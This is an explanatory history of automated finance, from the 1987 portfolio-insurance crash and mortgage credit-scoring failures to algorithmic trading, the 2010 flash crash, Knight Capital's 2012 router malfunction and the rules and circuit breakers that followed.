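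Index arbitrage normally keeps the prices of futures and shares in line. When futures are cheaper than the shares they represent, arbitrageurs buy futures and sell shares, which supports the futures price and passes the selling on to the stock exchange. On Monday afternoon the exchange's automated order system, DOT, fell so far behind that arbitrageurs could not rely on it, and some withdrew. Portfolio insurers kept selling futures, now to fewer buyers. Shares would have fetched more, but several insurers had no authority to sell their clients' shares. The futures price dropped far below the value of the shares, which looked to potential buyers of shares like a forecast of further falls. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter of trading.

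In *The Crash of 1987*, Bookstaber (2017), who was closely involved in the events, attributes the crash mainly to the combination of a rule to sell as prices fell and a futures market that moved faster than the stock exchange.

### How much of the fall the insurers caused

*Stock Market Crashes* (1993), published by the Boston Fed, calls this account the "Cascade Theory" and describes it as perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. The inventors of portfolio insurance rejected it. Leland told the Los Angeles Times that it was "preposterous" to say LOR had caused the collapse. In *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, Rubinstein (1988) estimated that insurance accounted for perhaps 12% of the change in net sold positions that day, and thought it unlikely to have mattered much compared with the trade deficit, the falling dollar and other bad news. Staff at the futures regulator,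 the CFTC (1988), found "inherent problems" with the cascade theory. They thought it explained at most a brief realignment of futures and share prices, which resulted from a general fall in what investors would pay for stocks.

Rubinstein's 12% and the Task Force's 40% measure different things, and neither measures how far portfolio insurers' selling moved prices. That depended on how many people were willing to buy and how many others sold because they expected the insurers to sell.

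Markets where few funds used portfolio insurance also fell. London lost almost 22% over 19 and 20 October, and Tokyo lost 16.9%. This is good evidence that something besides portfolio insurance contributed to the falls, though the SEC staff found that American markets mostly led the foreign ones. The timing in Tokyo fits that finding, since share prices there fell 2.5% on Monday, before New York opened, and just under 15% the next day. The timing in London fits less well, because share prices there were already down 10% by midday on Monday. But a storm had closed the London market on Friday, so part of that drop was a late reaction to New York's losses.

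The American market did not recover quickly either. The Dow settled between 1,900 and 2,000 in late 1987, regaining only a fifth to a third of what it had lost since 13 October. If forced selling had been the whole explanation, bargain hunters should have reversed most of the fall within weeks.

The best evidence that the insurers' selling worsened the crash comes from Tuesday. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in S&P 500 futures at 12:15 p.m., which cut most insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the insurers started selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The suspension also hid the alarming futures price, so the insurers' absence can't explain the whole rally. Even so, these price movements are hard to reconcile with the claim that the insurers' selling hardly mattered. The insurers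 probably made a serious fall much faster and deeper, and their clients' extra buying had helped to push prices up beforehand.

### Who was in control

The pension funds and other clients kept formal authority to stop their own sales, though they could not stop other investors from selling. A few used that authority. The Auto Club of Southern California, which had $110 million under LOR's system, overrode the computer on Monday and sold at better prices on Tuesday and Wednesday. It was also lucky, since at one point on Tuesday futures prices implied a Dow of 1,400. San Diego Gas & Electric had chosen a program meant to limit its losses to 5%, but its pension fund lost 17% to 20%.

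On Monday, LOR could not sell as much as its own rule required. It sold 2,000 futures contracts, worth about $250 million, and O'Brien said it had needed to sell at least three times as many. "You cannot hedge in markets where you cannot transact," he told the Los Angeles Times. Clients bore the loss if their program fell short of its promised minimum return. Rubinstein maintained that most programs still met theirs, and some clients escaped unharmed, including a $65 million Kidder, Peabody fund that had sold all its stocks by Friday.

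Other investors also could not see how much selling the rule would produce. If funds had bought real puts, heavy demand would have raised the price of protection and warned everyone. Rubinstein said in 2000 that LOR had considered publishing its planned futures trades in the *Wall Street Journal* but feared that people would blame the announcement for any fall that followed. LOR also tried to announce trades a few hours ahead but found rules against it.

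The exchanges had more effective control than the clients or LOR, because they could close the markets where the rule traded. They acted without a common plan. On Tuesday the New York exchange barred brokers from using DOT for index arbitrage for their own accounts. That reduced selling in New York but also removed buyers from the futures market in Chicago, where prices then fell 27% in just over two hours.

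Before the market opened on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve announced that it stood ready to supply the financial system with cash. It was concerned that banks might stop lending to the brokers and clearinghouses (the firms that guarantee and settle trades), which needed billions of dollars to complete Monday's transactions. It did not intervene in the trading itself. The Task Force thought there had been a real possibility of far worse consequences without the announcement.

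Leaving was easy once the damage was done. By January 1988, use of portfolio insurance had fallen by about two-thirds.

### The trading halts of 1988

A year after the crash, the American stock exchanges and futures markets agreed on a "circuit breaker" that would halt trading on all of them, described in *October Recollections* (Ruder, 1988). If the Dow fell 250 points below the previous day's close, all the markets would close for an hour. If it fell another 150 points, the stock markets would close for two hours and the futures markets for the rest of the day. During a halt, firms could check their credit and exchanges could publish the imbalance between buy and sell orders, which might attract buyers. A milder "shock absorber" applied to S&P 500 futures. If they fell 12 points, roughly equivalent to 96 points on the Dow, the Chicago exchange would not let them fall further for half an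 hour.

Had the first circuit breaker been in place on 19 October 1987, it would have halted trading shortly before 2 p.m., when the Dow was already down 11%. Critics objected that markets should never close, and a halt does stop people from selling when they want to. The Task Force answered that jammed systems and improvised suspensions had closed markets that October anyway. Uncertainty about a closure may also have done harm. The Dow lost 100 points on Monday the 19th after reports spread that the New York exchange might shut.

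A trading halt also makes portfolio insurance less reliable, since a fund can fall below its floor if stocks reopen much lower. The Task Force considered this an advantage because insurers who knew the market could close would be less likely to assume they could always sell huge amounts quickly.

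## 1995 to 2008: scored mortgages, securitisation and the defaults the models missed

Portfolio insurance failed within days because many funds tried to sell at once, but the weakness in credit scoring took longer to appear. A model based on scores predicts defaults well as long as lenders keep choosing borrowers the way they did when analysts collected the data. But a lender that sells its loans to investors who look mainly at the score has less reason to keep making its other checks. After 1995, American lenders sold a growing share of their riskier mortgages to investors who never met the borrowers, and by 2007 those mortgages were defaulting far more often than the models had predicted.

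### Why distant investors wanted a score

Securitisation turns loans into securities that investors can trade. A lender makes mortgages and sells them to an issuer, often an investment bank, which puts them into a large pool. A separate legal entity holds the pool and passes the borrowers' payments on to investors. The issuer usually divides the investors' claims into layers called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only once the tranches below it are gone. Rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P estimate likely losses and grade each tranche separately, so a senior tranche can earn the top grade, AAA, even if the loans are risky.

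Unlike Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, private issuers did not guarantee payment on the loans they securitised, so their investors had to price the risk of default on thousands of loans they would never inspect. Credit scores suited these investors because a score meant the same thing whichever lender had made the loan.

Hard information, such as a credit score or the size of the deposit, is anything a lender can record in a file and a stranger can verify. Soft information is what a loan officer learns by looking closely at the house or talking to the borrower, for example that she may soon lose her job. A lender that keeps its loans benefits from knowing this, but an investor can't verify it and so won't pay extra for it. A lender planning to sell the loan therefore has less reason to spend time finding out.

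Private securitisation grew mainly with subprime loans, which had higher interest rates and went to borrowers with weaker credit or little money to put down. Keys, Piskorski and colleagues (2013), in *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust*, report that subprime lending rose from $65 billion in 1995 to over $500 billion in 2006. Lenders also asked for less paperwork. Zhao, in *Underwriting*, quotes a former mortgage banker who attributed this to automated underwriting, saying that lenders began to collect only what the software required.

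### The jump at 620

*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) tests whether selling loans made lenders careless by comparing borrowers on either side of a FICO score of 620, who were nearly identical except that loans to those above it were easier to sell. Comparing the loans lenders sold with the loans they kept would have been less reliable, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told lenders in the 1990s to be wary of scores below 620, and Keys and colleagues argue that private investors adopted that number as a rule of thumb for what to buy.

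The data cover more than a million securitised subprime home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among low-documentation loans, which did not require borrowers to document their income, about twice as many went to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to those just below it. The number of Americans with each score changes smoothly around 620, so lenders or investors must have caused the jump.

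Low-documentation borrowers with credit scores just above 620 were 10–25% more likely to default within two years than those just below, although their higher scores should have made them very slightly better risks. The gap was 0.5 to 1 percentage point, on an average default rate of about 5%. Interest rates and deposits were much the same on both sides, so the borrowers above 620 were not paying for the extra risk. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked them less carefully because their loans were easier to sell.

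The number of fully documented loans doubled at a different credit score, 600, but their default rates did not jump there. That fits the explanation, since a loan officer has less to learn from talking to a borrower whose file already includes proof of income and assets.

Georgia and New Jersey provided another test when they passed laws against predatory lending, which they later relaxed. The laws made investors reluctant to buy loans from those states. While the laws were in force, the jump in the number of loans at a credit score of 620 shrank by about 95%, and borrowers above that score defaulted less than those below it.

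### A different explanation for the same line

In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman agree that lenders checked borrowers with scores above 620 less carefully, but think the lenders were following instructions. In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac asked for a basic review of borrowers above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Lenders that sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were contractually required to follow such guidance. The two companies also wrote the cut-offs into their underwriting software, which lenders used even for loans they meant to keep or sell to private investors. A person was therefore more likely to look at the file of an applicant who scored 619 than of one who scored 620.

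A sharp score cutoff for manual review can make sense even for a lender that keeps every loan. Suppose a review costs $1,000 and catches half of the applicants who would default, and each default costs $40,000. The review pays for itself only if the chance of default is above 5%. If the chance is about 5% at a score of 620, the lender reviews everyone below 620 and nobody above it. The default rate among approved borrowers then jumps from about 2.6% just below the cutoff to 5% just above it, even though the lender has sold no loans.

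Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans lenders had kept, unlike the main data in the first study. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate rose by 3.3 percentage points at 620, but the share that lenders sold hardly changed. Among larger loans, which almost only private investors bought, the default rate rose by 3.4 points and the share sold by just 2 points, from about 81%. Lenders were still using the cut-off in 2008 and 2009, after private securitisation had shut down. In Georgia and New Jersey, borrowers above the cut-off defaulted about as often as those below it when the laws were not in force. If easier sales had made lenders careless, the borrowers above it should have defaulted more.

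Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) replied in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* that researchers should judge the private market separately from Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's. Among low-documentation loans meant for private investors, lenders did sell a larger share of those with credit scores above 620, and sold them over a month sooner. One large subprime lender's records also showed more self-employed borrowers just above 620 than just below. These borrowers had less steady incomes, and the lender knew they were self-employed but did not tell investors.

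Bubb and Kaufman answered that the two markets overlapped, since 18% of the smaller loans had belonged at different times to both a private securitiser and Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. They also objected to studying low-documentation loans alone, because lenders decide how much paperwork to demand and they demanded less above 620. The method therefore selects loans by what it is meant to measure.

Bubb and Kaufman have the better argument about whether comparing loans on either side of 620 can test the effect of securitisation. The test requires that only the ease of selling a loan changes at 620, and lenders had separate instructions to change their checks there. But this doesn't show that securitisation left lenders as careful as before. Lenders sold 91% of the smaller loans in the sample, with almost no difference between the two sides of 620. If selling loans made lenders careless, it would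 have done so on both sides, and the comparison could not detect it.

### How a model fails when lenders change

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, ran a broader test that did not depend on a cut-off. They fitted a default model, similar to one that S&P used, to subprime loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of such loans. The model used hard information, such as the borrower's score, the loan's size relative to the house's value, the interest rate and the level of documentation. They then applied it to loans made from 2001 to 2006, when lenders securitised about 70%. It predicted that about 6% of the loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9% did. For loans made in 2006, its prediction was 25.5 percentage points too low.

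They argue that this happened because lenders had stopped collecting soft information. For example, 1,000 applicants might have the same score and deposit. Of these, 800 have secure incomes and a 5% chance of default, while 200 have shaky incomes and a 40% chance, which the score doesn't reveal but a conversation would. A loan officer interviews everyone and refuses those 200. Of the 800 who get loans, 40 default, so an analyst correctly records a 5% default rate for people with this score.

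Then the lender starts selling its loans and stops interviewing applicants. The 1,000 applicants and their scores are the same as before, but the lender now lends to all of them. The model predicts 50 defaults, and 120 borrowers (12%) default, 40 from the first group and 80 from the second.

Suppose each loan in a pool is for $200,000 and each default costs investors $80,000. Investors expect 50 defaults and a loss of $4 million, but 120 borrowers default and the pool loses $9.6 million. If the junior tranche absorbs the first $6 million of losses, the senior investors think they have a comfortable margin of $2 million, but they lose $3.6 million.

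(Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship can break down when people change their behaviour in response to a new policy.)

The model's errors fit this explanation. It did worst on borrowers with low credit scores, small deposits or little documentation, the people lenders would have learned most about by talking to them. Rajan and colleagues also used a model built on the earliest low-documentation loans to predict defaults on those from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation had spread, and its average error was close to zero. Lenders also seem to have relied increasingly on hard information when setting interest rates. The credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

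The average subprime borrower's credit score in these data rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, so borrowers seemed to be getting safer.

Fraud probably caused some of the errors too. According to Zhao, brokers and lenders commonly exaggerated borrowers' incomes, and some worked with appraisers who overvalued the house. An inflated valuation lowers a loan's estimated risk in any model that uses it, even if the lender's own checks haven't changed.

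### Falling house prices

Many economists put more weight on house prices, which fell by 35% on average. Suppose a borrower owes $190,000 on a $200,000 house and loses her job. If prices have risen by 10%, she can sell for $220,000 and repay the loan. If they have fallen by 35%, selling for $130,000 leaves her $60,000 short. Borrowing this much of a house's value was common by 2006, when subprime borrowers' first and second mortgages together averaged about 95% of it, among loans that reported both. While prices rose, borrowers in trouble could sell or refinance, which hid how risky the loans were.

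Falling house prices can't explain all of the models' failure. Rajan and colleagues found that their model already predicted too few defaults on loans made between 2001 and 2004, while prices were still rising. When they refitted it each year with newer loans and added the change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan, about half of the error remained. That is only a rough estimate of the share that house prices don't explain. It could be too high, because a statewide average understates the fall in the worst-hit towns, or too low, because refitting the model on recent loans also corrects for some of the decline in screening.

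The two causes also made each other worse. If falling prices had doubled every borrower's chance of default in the example above, defaults would have risen from 40 to 80 at the lender that still interviewed applicants, and from 120 to 240 at the lender that didn't. Weak screening looks like a smaller problem when prices are rising, and falling prices do less damage to a lender that screens well.

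### Wider access to credit

Scoring and automated underwriting also helped people who could not have borrowed before to get loans. In their 2013 survey, Keys and colleagues list cheaper information as one reason why lending to riskier borrowers spread when it did. Since the mid-1990s, technology had cut the cost of making a loan and helped lenders to judge borrowers and houses. The subprime share of new mortgages rose from 6% in 2002 to 20% in 2006, and home ownership reached a record 69% in 2004. Scoring can't explain all of this growth, because long-term interest rates also fell and foreign money flowed into American bonds in those years.

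On one view, the new loans were good for both borrowers and lenders, given what they expected at the time. A borrower with a low income could start with small payments and refinance as the house gained value. On the other view, lenders and underwriters used complicated loans to profit from borrowers and investors who didn't understand them. The survey finds some evidence for both views. Evidence for the second includes research by Bucks and Pence showing that many borrowers, especially those with adjustable rates, did not know the terms of their mortgages. People who bought near the peak and then lost the house benefited much less from access to credit.

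### Who could change the standards, and who lost money

By 2006, no single company could tighten standards across the whole mortgage market, as Freddie Mac had begun to do with its 1995 letter. Lenders still had formal authority to refuse any application. But independent lenders had little capital and funded their loans with short-term credit until they could sell them, so they depended on what loan buyers would accept.

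Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still bought about three-quarters of the securitised loans within their size limit between 2003 and 2007. They could cut off a lender that broke their rules, as Fannie Mae did with the subprime lender New Century in March 2007. In subprime, however, they competed with private securitisers, and a lender could offer a loan to another buyer if one turned it down. The government had also set them affordable housing targets, which Zhao says led them into riskier mortgages.

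In the private market, investment banks chose which loans to pool but needed a rating agency to grade the result. A Georgia law of October 2002 allowed unlimited punitive damages against lenders that broke it, and extended the liability to later buyers of the loan. Fitch, Moody's and S&P were reluctant to rate pools that contained Georgia loans. Their reluctance helped to change the law, which the legislature had weakened by April 2003. Bubb and Kaufman, however, found no fall in the share of loans that lenders sold under such laws.

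The rating agencies could have made low-documentation loans less attractive to every private securitiser by assuming that more of them would default. S&P raised its predicted defaults on no-documentation loans by about 60% in November 2007, after the crisis had begun.

The rating agencies had not put their own money into the securities they rated. Lenders typically had to take back a loan only if it defaulted within three months, though many went out of business in the crisis. Investors in private mortgage securities bore most of the risk of later defaults. An index tied to AAA subprime tranches fell about 45% in the eight months from July 2007. Investors could sue if a lender had misdescribed its loans, but this took years. Bank of America, which had bought Countrywide, agreed to an $8.5 billion settlement over Countrywide's loans in 2011. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to honour their guarantees,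 and the federal government took control of both companies.

Many borrowers lost their homes, and securitisation made it harder for them to renegotiate their loans. A bank that had kept a loan could decide whether to accept smaller payments instead of foreclosing. Once the loan was in a pool, it belonged to many investors, and a separate company, the servicer, dealt with the borrower. The 2013 survey by Keys and colleagues found overwhelming evidence that this arrangement limited renegotiation, even where a new deal might have left the investors better off as a group.

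## 1998 to 2014: computers take over the execution of trades

While mortgage investors were learning to rely on scores, fund managers gave computers a narrower job. The managers still chose which shares to buy, but programs increasingly decided when, where and in what quantities. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008) put algorithms' share of American trading volume at about a third, up from almost nothing ten years earlier.

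"Algorithmic trading" can mean three things. An execution program carries out a decision that a person has already made, such as buying 30,000 shares of IBM. An automated market maker uses its owner's money to offer both to buy and to sell the same share, and earns the difference between the two prices. An automated strategy chooses which positions to take, as portfolio insurance did in 1987. High-frequency trading is defined by its speed and volume, and includes some market making and some automated strategies. High-frequency firms buy and sell all day, often reversing a trade within seconds, and end the day holding almost nothing.

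### How an execution program works

An execution program imitates the floor broker a pension fund could have hired in the 1990s to buy those 30,000 shares. The broker would stand at the IBM post on the New York Stock Exchange and buy a little at a time, using his own judgement, so that his buying didn't push up the price.

Suppose sellers are offering 1,000 shares at $50.00, another 1,000 at $50.01, and so on. A fund that buys 30,000 shares at once pays $50.29 each for the last thousand, and $4,350 more overall than if every share had cost $50.00. If a program instead buys 2,000 shares a minute for 15 minutes, and new sellers refill the offers every minute, the extra cost is $10 a minute, or $150. By buying slowly, the fund risks the price rising in the meantime, or other traders noticing the pattern and buying first.

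Many programs trade in proportion to recent market volume. A fund might set its program to buy 10% of whatever traded in the previous minute, so the program would buy 2,000 shares if 20,000 had changed hands, or 500 if 5,000 had. The fund can add a price limit, such as $50.05, but then the program may not finish the order. These settings matter far more on a bad day than on a quiet one.

Trading programs were cheaper than floor brokers, and by 2008 nearly every large broker offered its institutional clients a choice of them. A fund that disliked one program could easily switch to another for its next order.

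### Rules that favoured computers

Changes in American rules made the human broker's job harder. In 1998 the SEC adopted Regulation ATS, which let electronic trading venues match buyers with sellers without registering as exchanges. One of them, BATS, later became an exchange (SIFMA, *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026*, 2026). In 2001 the markets began to quote prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar. Traders could now undercut each other by a penny, and the number of shares on offer at the best price fell sharply, so brokers had to split large orders into more pieces.

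In 2005, the SEC adopted Regulation NMS. Its order protection rule stops a venue from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is showing. The rule protects only prices that a computer can trade on immediately, so an exchange that still handled orders by hand risked losing them to faster exchanges. Funds also had a practical reason to use programs, though no rule required it, because a person could not watch a dozen venues whose prices changed many times a second.

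### What happened to the cost of trading

The spread is the gap between the lowest price at which someone will sell a share and the highest price at which someone will buy it. Anyone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses the spread, so it is a common measure of trading costs. American spreads narrowed between 2001 and 2005 while algorithmic trading grew, though one trend need not have caused the other.

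Hendershott and colleagues found a way to test this. Until 2003, clerks on the floor of the New York exchange typed in most changes to the best prices. The exchange automated the job between January and May that year, a few shares at a time. Quicker prices helped algorithms much more than they helped people, and electronic messages about the most active shares rose by about 50%. The researchers could therefore compare shares that already had automatic quotes with shares that did not yet have them.

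For the largest companies, the cost of a trade, measured from the midpoint between the two best prices, fell by 0.17 basis points (hundredths of a percent). That is around 5% of the average cost over the longer period from 2001 to 2005, which was 3.67 basis points. The saving on 1,000 shares at the average price of $45.90 was 78 cents. The best quoted prices improved by more, 0.50 basis points, though they applied to slightly fewer shares. The test showed no clear effect for small companies, perhaps because most of them switched on the same day, which left little to compare.

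Market makers earned more per trade, although Hendershott and colleagues had expected competition among algorithms to reduce their earnings. Algorithms could withdraw an outdated offer before a better-informed trader accepted it, and the firms that owned them kept part of the savings. The researchers suggest that there were too few good algorithms in 2003 for competition to eliminate this profit.

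Spreads seem to have stayed low. In Virtu's *US Market Structure April 2026* (2026), the median spread for an S&P 500 company is 6.4 basis points. The average for the largest companies between 2001 and 2005 was about 10.6. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different shares and average them differently. Investors probably gained from automation on ordinary days, by a little on each trade and a lot in total.

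### The race for speed

A market maker's offer can go out of date in a thousandth of a second. Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares of an index fund at $100.01 when the price of index futures jumps, so that the shares are now worth $100.05. The market maker and nine other firms see the jump at the same moment. The market maker tries to cancel the offer, and the others try to accept it, which would earn the winner $40. The exchange handles messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so if all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker loses nine times in ten. It will recover its losses by charging everybody a wider spread.

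In 2015 the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that the profit from trading on public news goes to the fastest firm. In their account, a firm that spends millions on a quicker connection wins more of these trades until its rivals do the same, so the spending never ends and investors get nothing for it. The economists proposed that exchanges collect orders over short intervals, such as a tenth of a second, and fill each batch at a single price. An advantage of a thousandth of a second would then be worthless in most intervals, and firms that wanted the same shares would have to bid against each other.

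Trading records fit the idea that fast firms accept outdated offers before other traders can update them. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every trade over four days in May 2010 in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500. Out of more than 15,000 accounts, it identified 16 that traded constantly but kept small positions. These accounts normally did 34% of the buying done by accepting another trader's offer. They did 58% of it just before the best offer price rose and 15% just after.

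This is consistent with the evidence on spreads. Hendershott and colleagues compared computers with clerks, whereas Budish, Cramton and Shim compared today's electronic markets with a better-designed one. Automation may have lowered the cost of trading while the race for speed kept it from falling further.

### 6 May 2010

That afternoon American share prices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what became known as the flash crash. The staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator published their findings in September, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary.

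Markets were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%, and the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a further fall. Press reports widely named the company as Waddell & Reed. It used an execution program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the company had taken more than five hours, using both human traders and programs that took account of price.

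High-frequency firms were probably among the first buyers, and built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the E-mini fell 3%. Index arbitrage spread the selling to shares, as it had in 1987.

By 2:45 there were too few other buyers, and the fast firms were mostly trading with one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but together added only about 200 to their holdings. Trading of this kind was a problem for a program that set its pace by volume. Suppose other traders normally exchange 10,000 contracts a minute. A program set to 9% will settle at about 990 a minute, counting its own sales in the volume. If fast firms resell each of its contracts five more times, it will settle at about 1,960. If they resell each one eleven times, it will keep speeding up until the order is finished.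 (The numbers are invented, but the regulators confirm that the program sold faster as volume rose.)

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The waiting orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

A second crisis began in shares just as the futures recovered. Many market makers had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp move so that staff could check the data and the firm's risks. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together the pauses left some shares with almost no buyers. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it falls to a chosen price. Some of these orders went through at "stub quotes", which market makers post only because the rules require them to quote a price.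 Shares in sound companies sold for a penny, and others for $100,000.

After the close, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m. An investor got back a $40 share that had sold for $15, but not one that had sold for $17. Nobody had known the cutoff beforehand, which had given market makers another reason to stay out of the market.

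### How far the program and the fast traders were to blame

In a reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), the Chicago exchange defended the seller, calling the sale a legitimate hedge that made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. But volume is a poor measure when fast firms can trade 27,000 contracts and end up with 200. A better measure is the number of contracts that somebody had to hold for longer than a few seconds. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their positions for the day sold over 80,000 contracts net, and those who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The program accounted for 35,000 of the sales. Without it the two sides would have roughly balanced, although buyers might also have bought less if the price hadn't dropped.

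Prices rose in the six minutes or so after the pause, even though the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts more than twice as fast as before. Its sales were dangerous only while buyers were scarce. A price limit, or a person watching the order with instructions to stop it, would probably have prevented much of the damage.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 fast accounts traded on 6 May much as they had on the three previous days. Their buying and selling kept the same relation to price changes as the market fell, and they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Slower market makers, who together never held more than about 1,500, did change their pattern. So the fast firms didn't cause the crash by suddenly behaving differently, but their combined positions were too small to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts, and no one in the E-mini market is obliged to keep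 buying. The fast firms' high share of volume on normal days had made the market look deeper than it was.

This study doesn't provide fully independent support for the official account, because the researchers had worked for the futures regulator, as employees or contractors, and the official report drew on an early version of their analysis. Some details are still disputed. The data firm Nanex argued that the big seller only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at the best price available.

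### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a router at the broker Knight Capital did something nobody had asked for, unlike the execution program of 6 May, which had followed its user's instructions. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in American shares. The SEC's account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

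Knight's router took in customers' "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it had filled each parent. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but had left the code in place. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the part that counted how many shares Power Peg had already bought or sold, and did not retest the function. After that change, Power Peg, if used, would keep sending child orders even after the parent had been filled.

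In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. It reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker in an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. No second person checked the installation, because Knight had no written procedure that required it.

From about 8 a.m. on the first day, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received some of the new orders, ran Power Peg, and kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. While filling 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. After 45 minutes, Knight owned about $3.5 billion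 of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Knight's staff had the authority to switch the router off, and senior people saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. The positions were in an account that also received trades from other sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit did not block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had also not told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair it while it was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, after which those servers also began to run Power Peg.

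Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second that morning. A $2 million limit that blocked orders automatically would have stopped the router almost at once, whereas a person had to notice the problem, understand it and feel sure enough to cut off the firm's customers. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way.

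Knight had every incentive to be careful because it would bear any loss itself, but that incentive did not prevent the loss. Within a year it had merged with a rival, GETCO.

### Limits that act before anyone notices

Knight had broken the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if their price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. This applies to the broker's own trades and to those of customers who use its connection. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, which the SEC did not accept as certification that the controls complied. Knight paid $12 million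 in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

The rule lets brokers choose their own limits but requires them to enforce those limits automatically. An institution that sends orders through a broker therefore accepts that the broker's software can block them.

Exchanges gained a similar power to pause trading when a share price moved sharply. The market-wide circuit breakers introduced after the 1987 crash had not triggered on 6 May 2010 because the market as a whole did not fall far enough. Within months, the SEC approved a trial of pauses for individual large companies' shares, which would stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Exchanges also got clearer standards for cancelling trades, so traders could better predict which ones would stand.

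Price halts would not have caught all of Knight's errors. The SEC describes price moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 companies. A faulty program can buy enormous quantities of shares without moving every price very far, so price halts and limits on each broker's orders catch different failures.

### Who fills small investors' orders

American brokers send most small investors' orders to wholesalers rather than to an exchange. A wholesaler is a trading firm that fills orders from its own holdings, and in many cases it pays the broker for sending them, a practice called payment for order flow.

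Suppose the best prices on the exchanges are $50.00 for someone selling a share and $50.04 for someone buying one. The wholesaler sells a customer 100 shares at $50.035 each, which saves the customer 50 cents in total, and pays the broker 20 cents. It can afford this because small investors rarely know something that is about to move the price, so trading with them is safer than trading with a hedge fund. The customer often pays no commission either. But the broker chooses the wholesaler, and if it had accepted 10 cents less, the customer might have got an even better price. The customer has the formal right to change brokers but very little information to help decide whether to do so.

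Wholesalers' share of American trading volume rose to 32% in 2025, and off-exchange venues as a whole handled 51%, according to the exchange operator MEMX's *Year in Review* (2026). The three biggest exchange groups together handled 45.1% of share volume in February 2026, according to SIFMA. Investment Executive reports an analysis of 14 large brokers in which payment for order flow involved 27% of share volume and 51% of options volume in 2025, and brokers earned $3 billion from the options alone.

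Two firms, Citadel Securities and Virtu, have been filling over 70% of small investors' share orders. They have charged the lowest trading costs of any wholesalers, which is evidence against the suspicion that they abuse their size, though outsiders can't observe such abuse directly. A clearer weakness appeared on 6 May 2010, when many wholesalers stopped filling orders themselves and sent most or all of them to the exchanges, where buyers were already disappearing. Many of the trades cancelled that evening had begun as small investors' orders.

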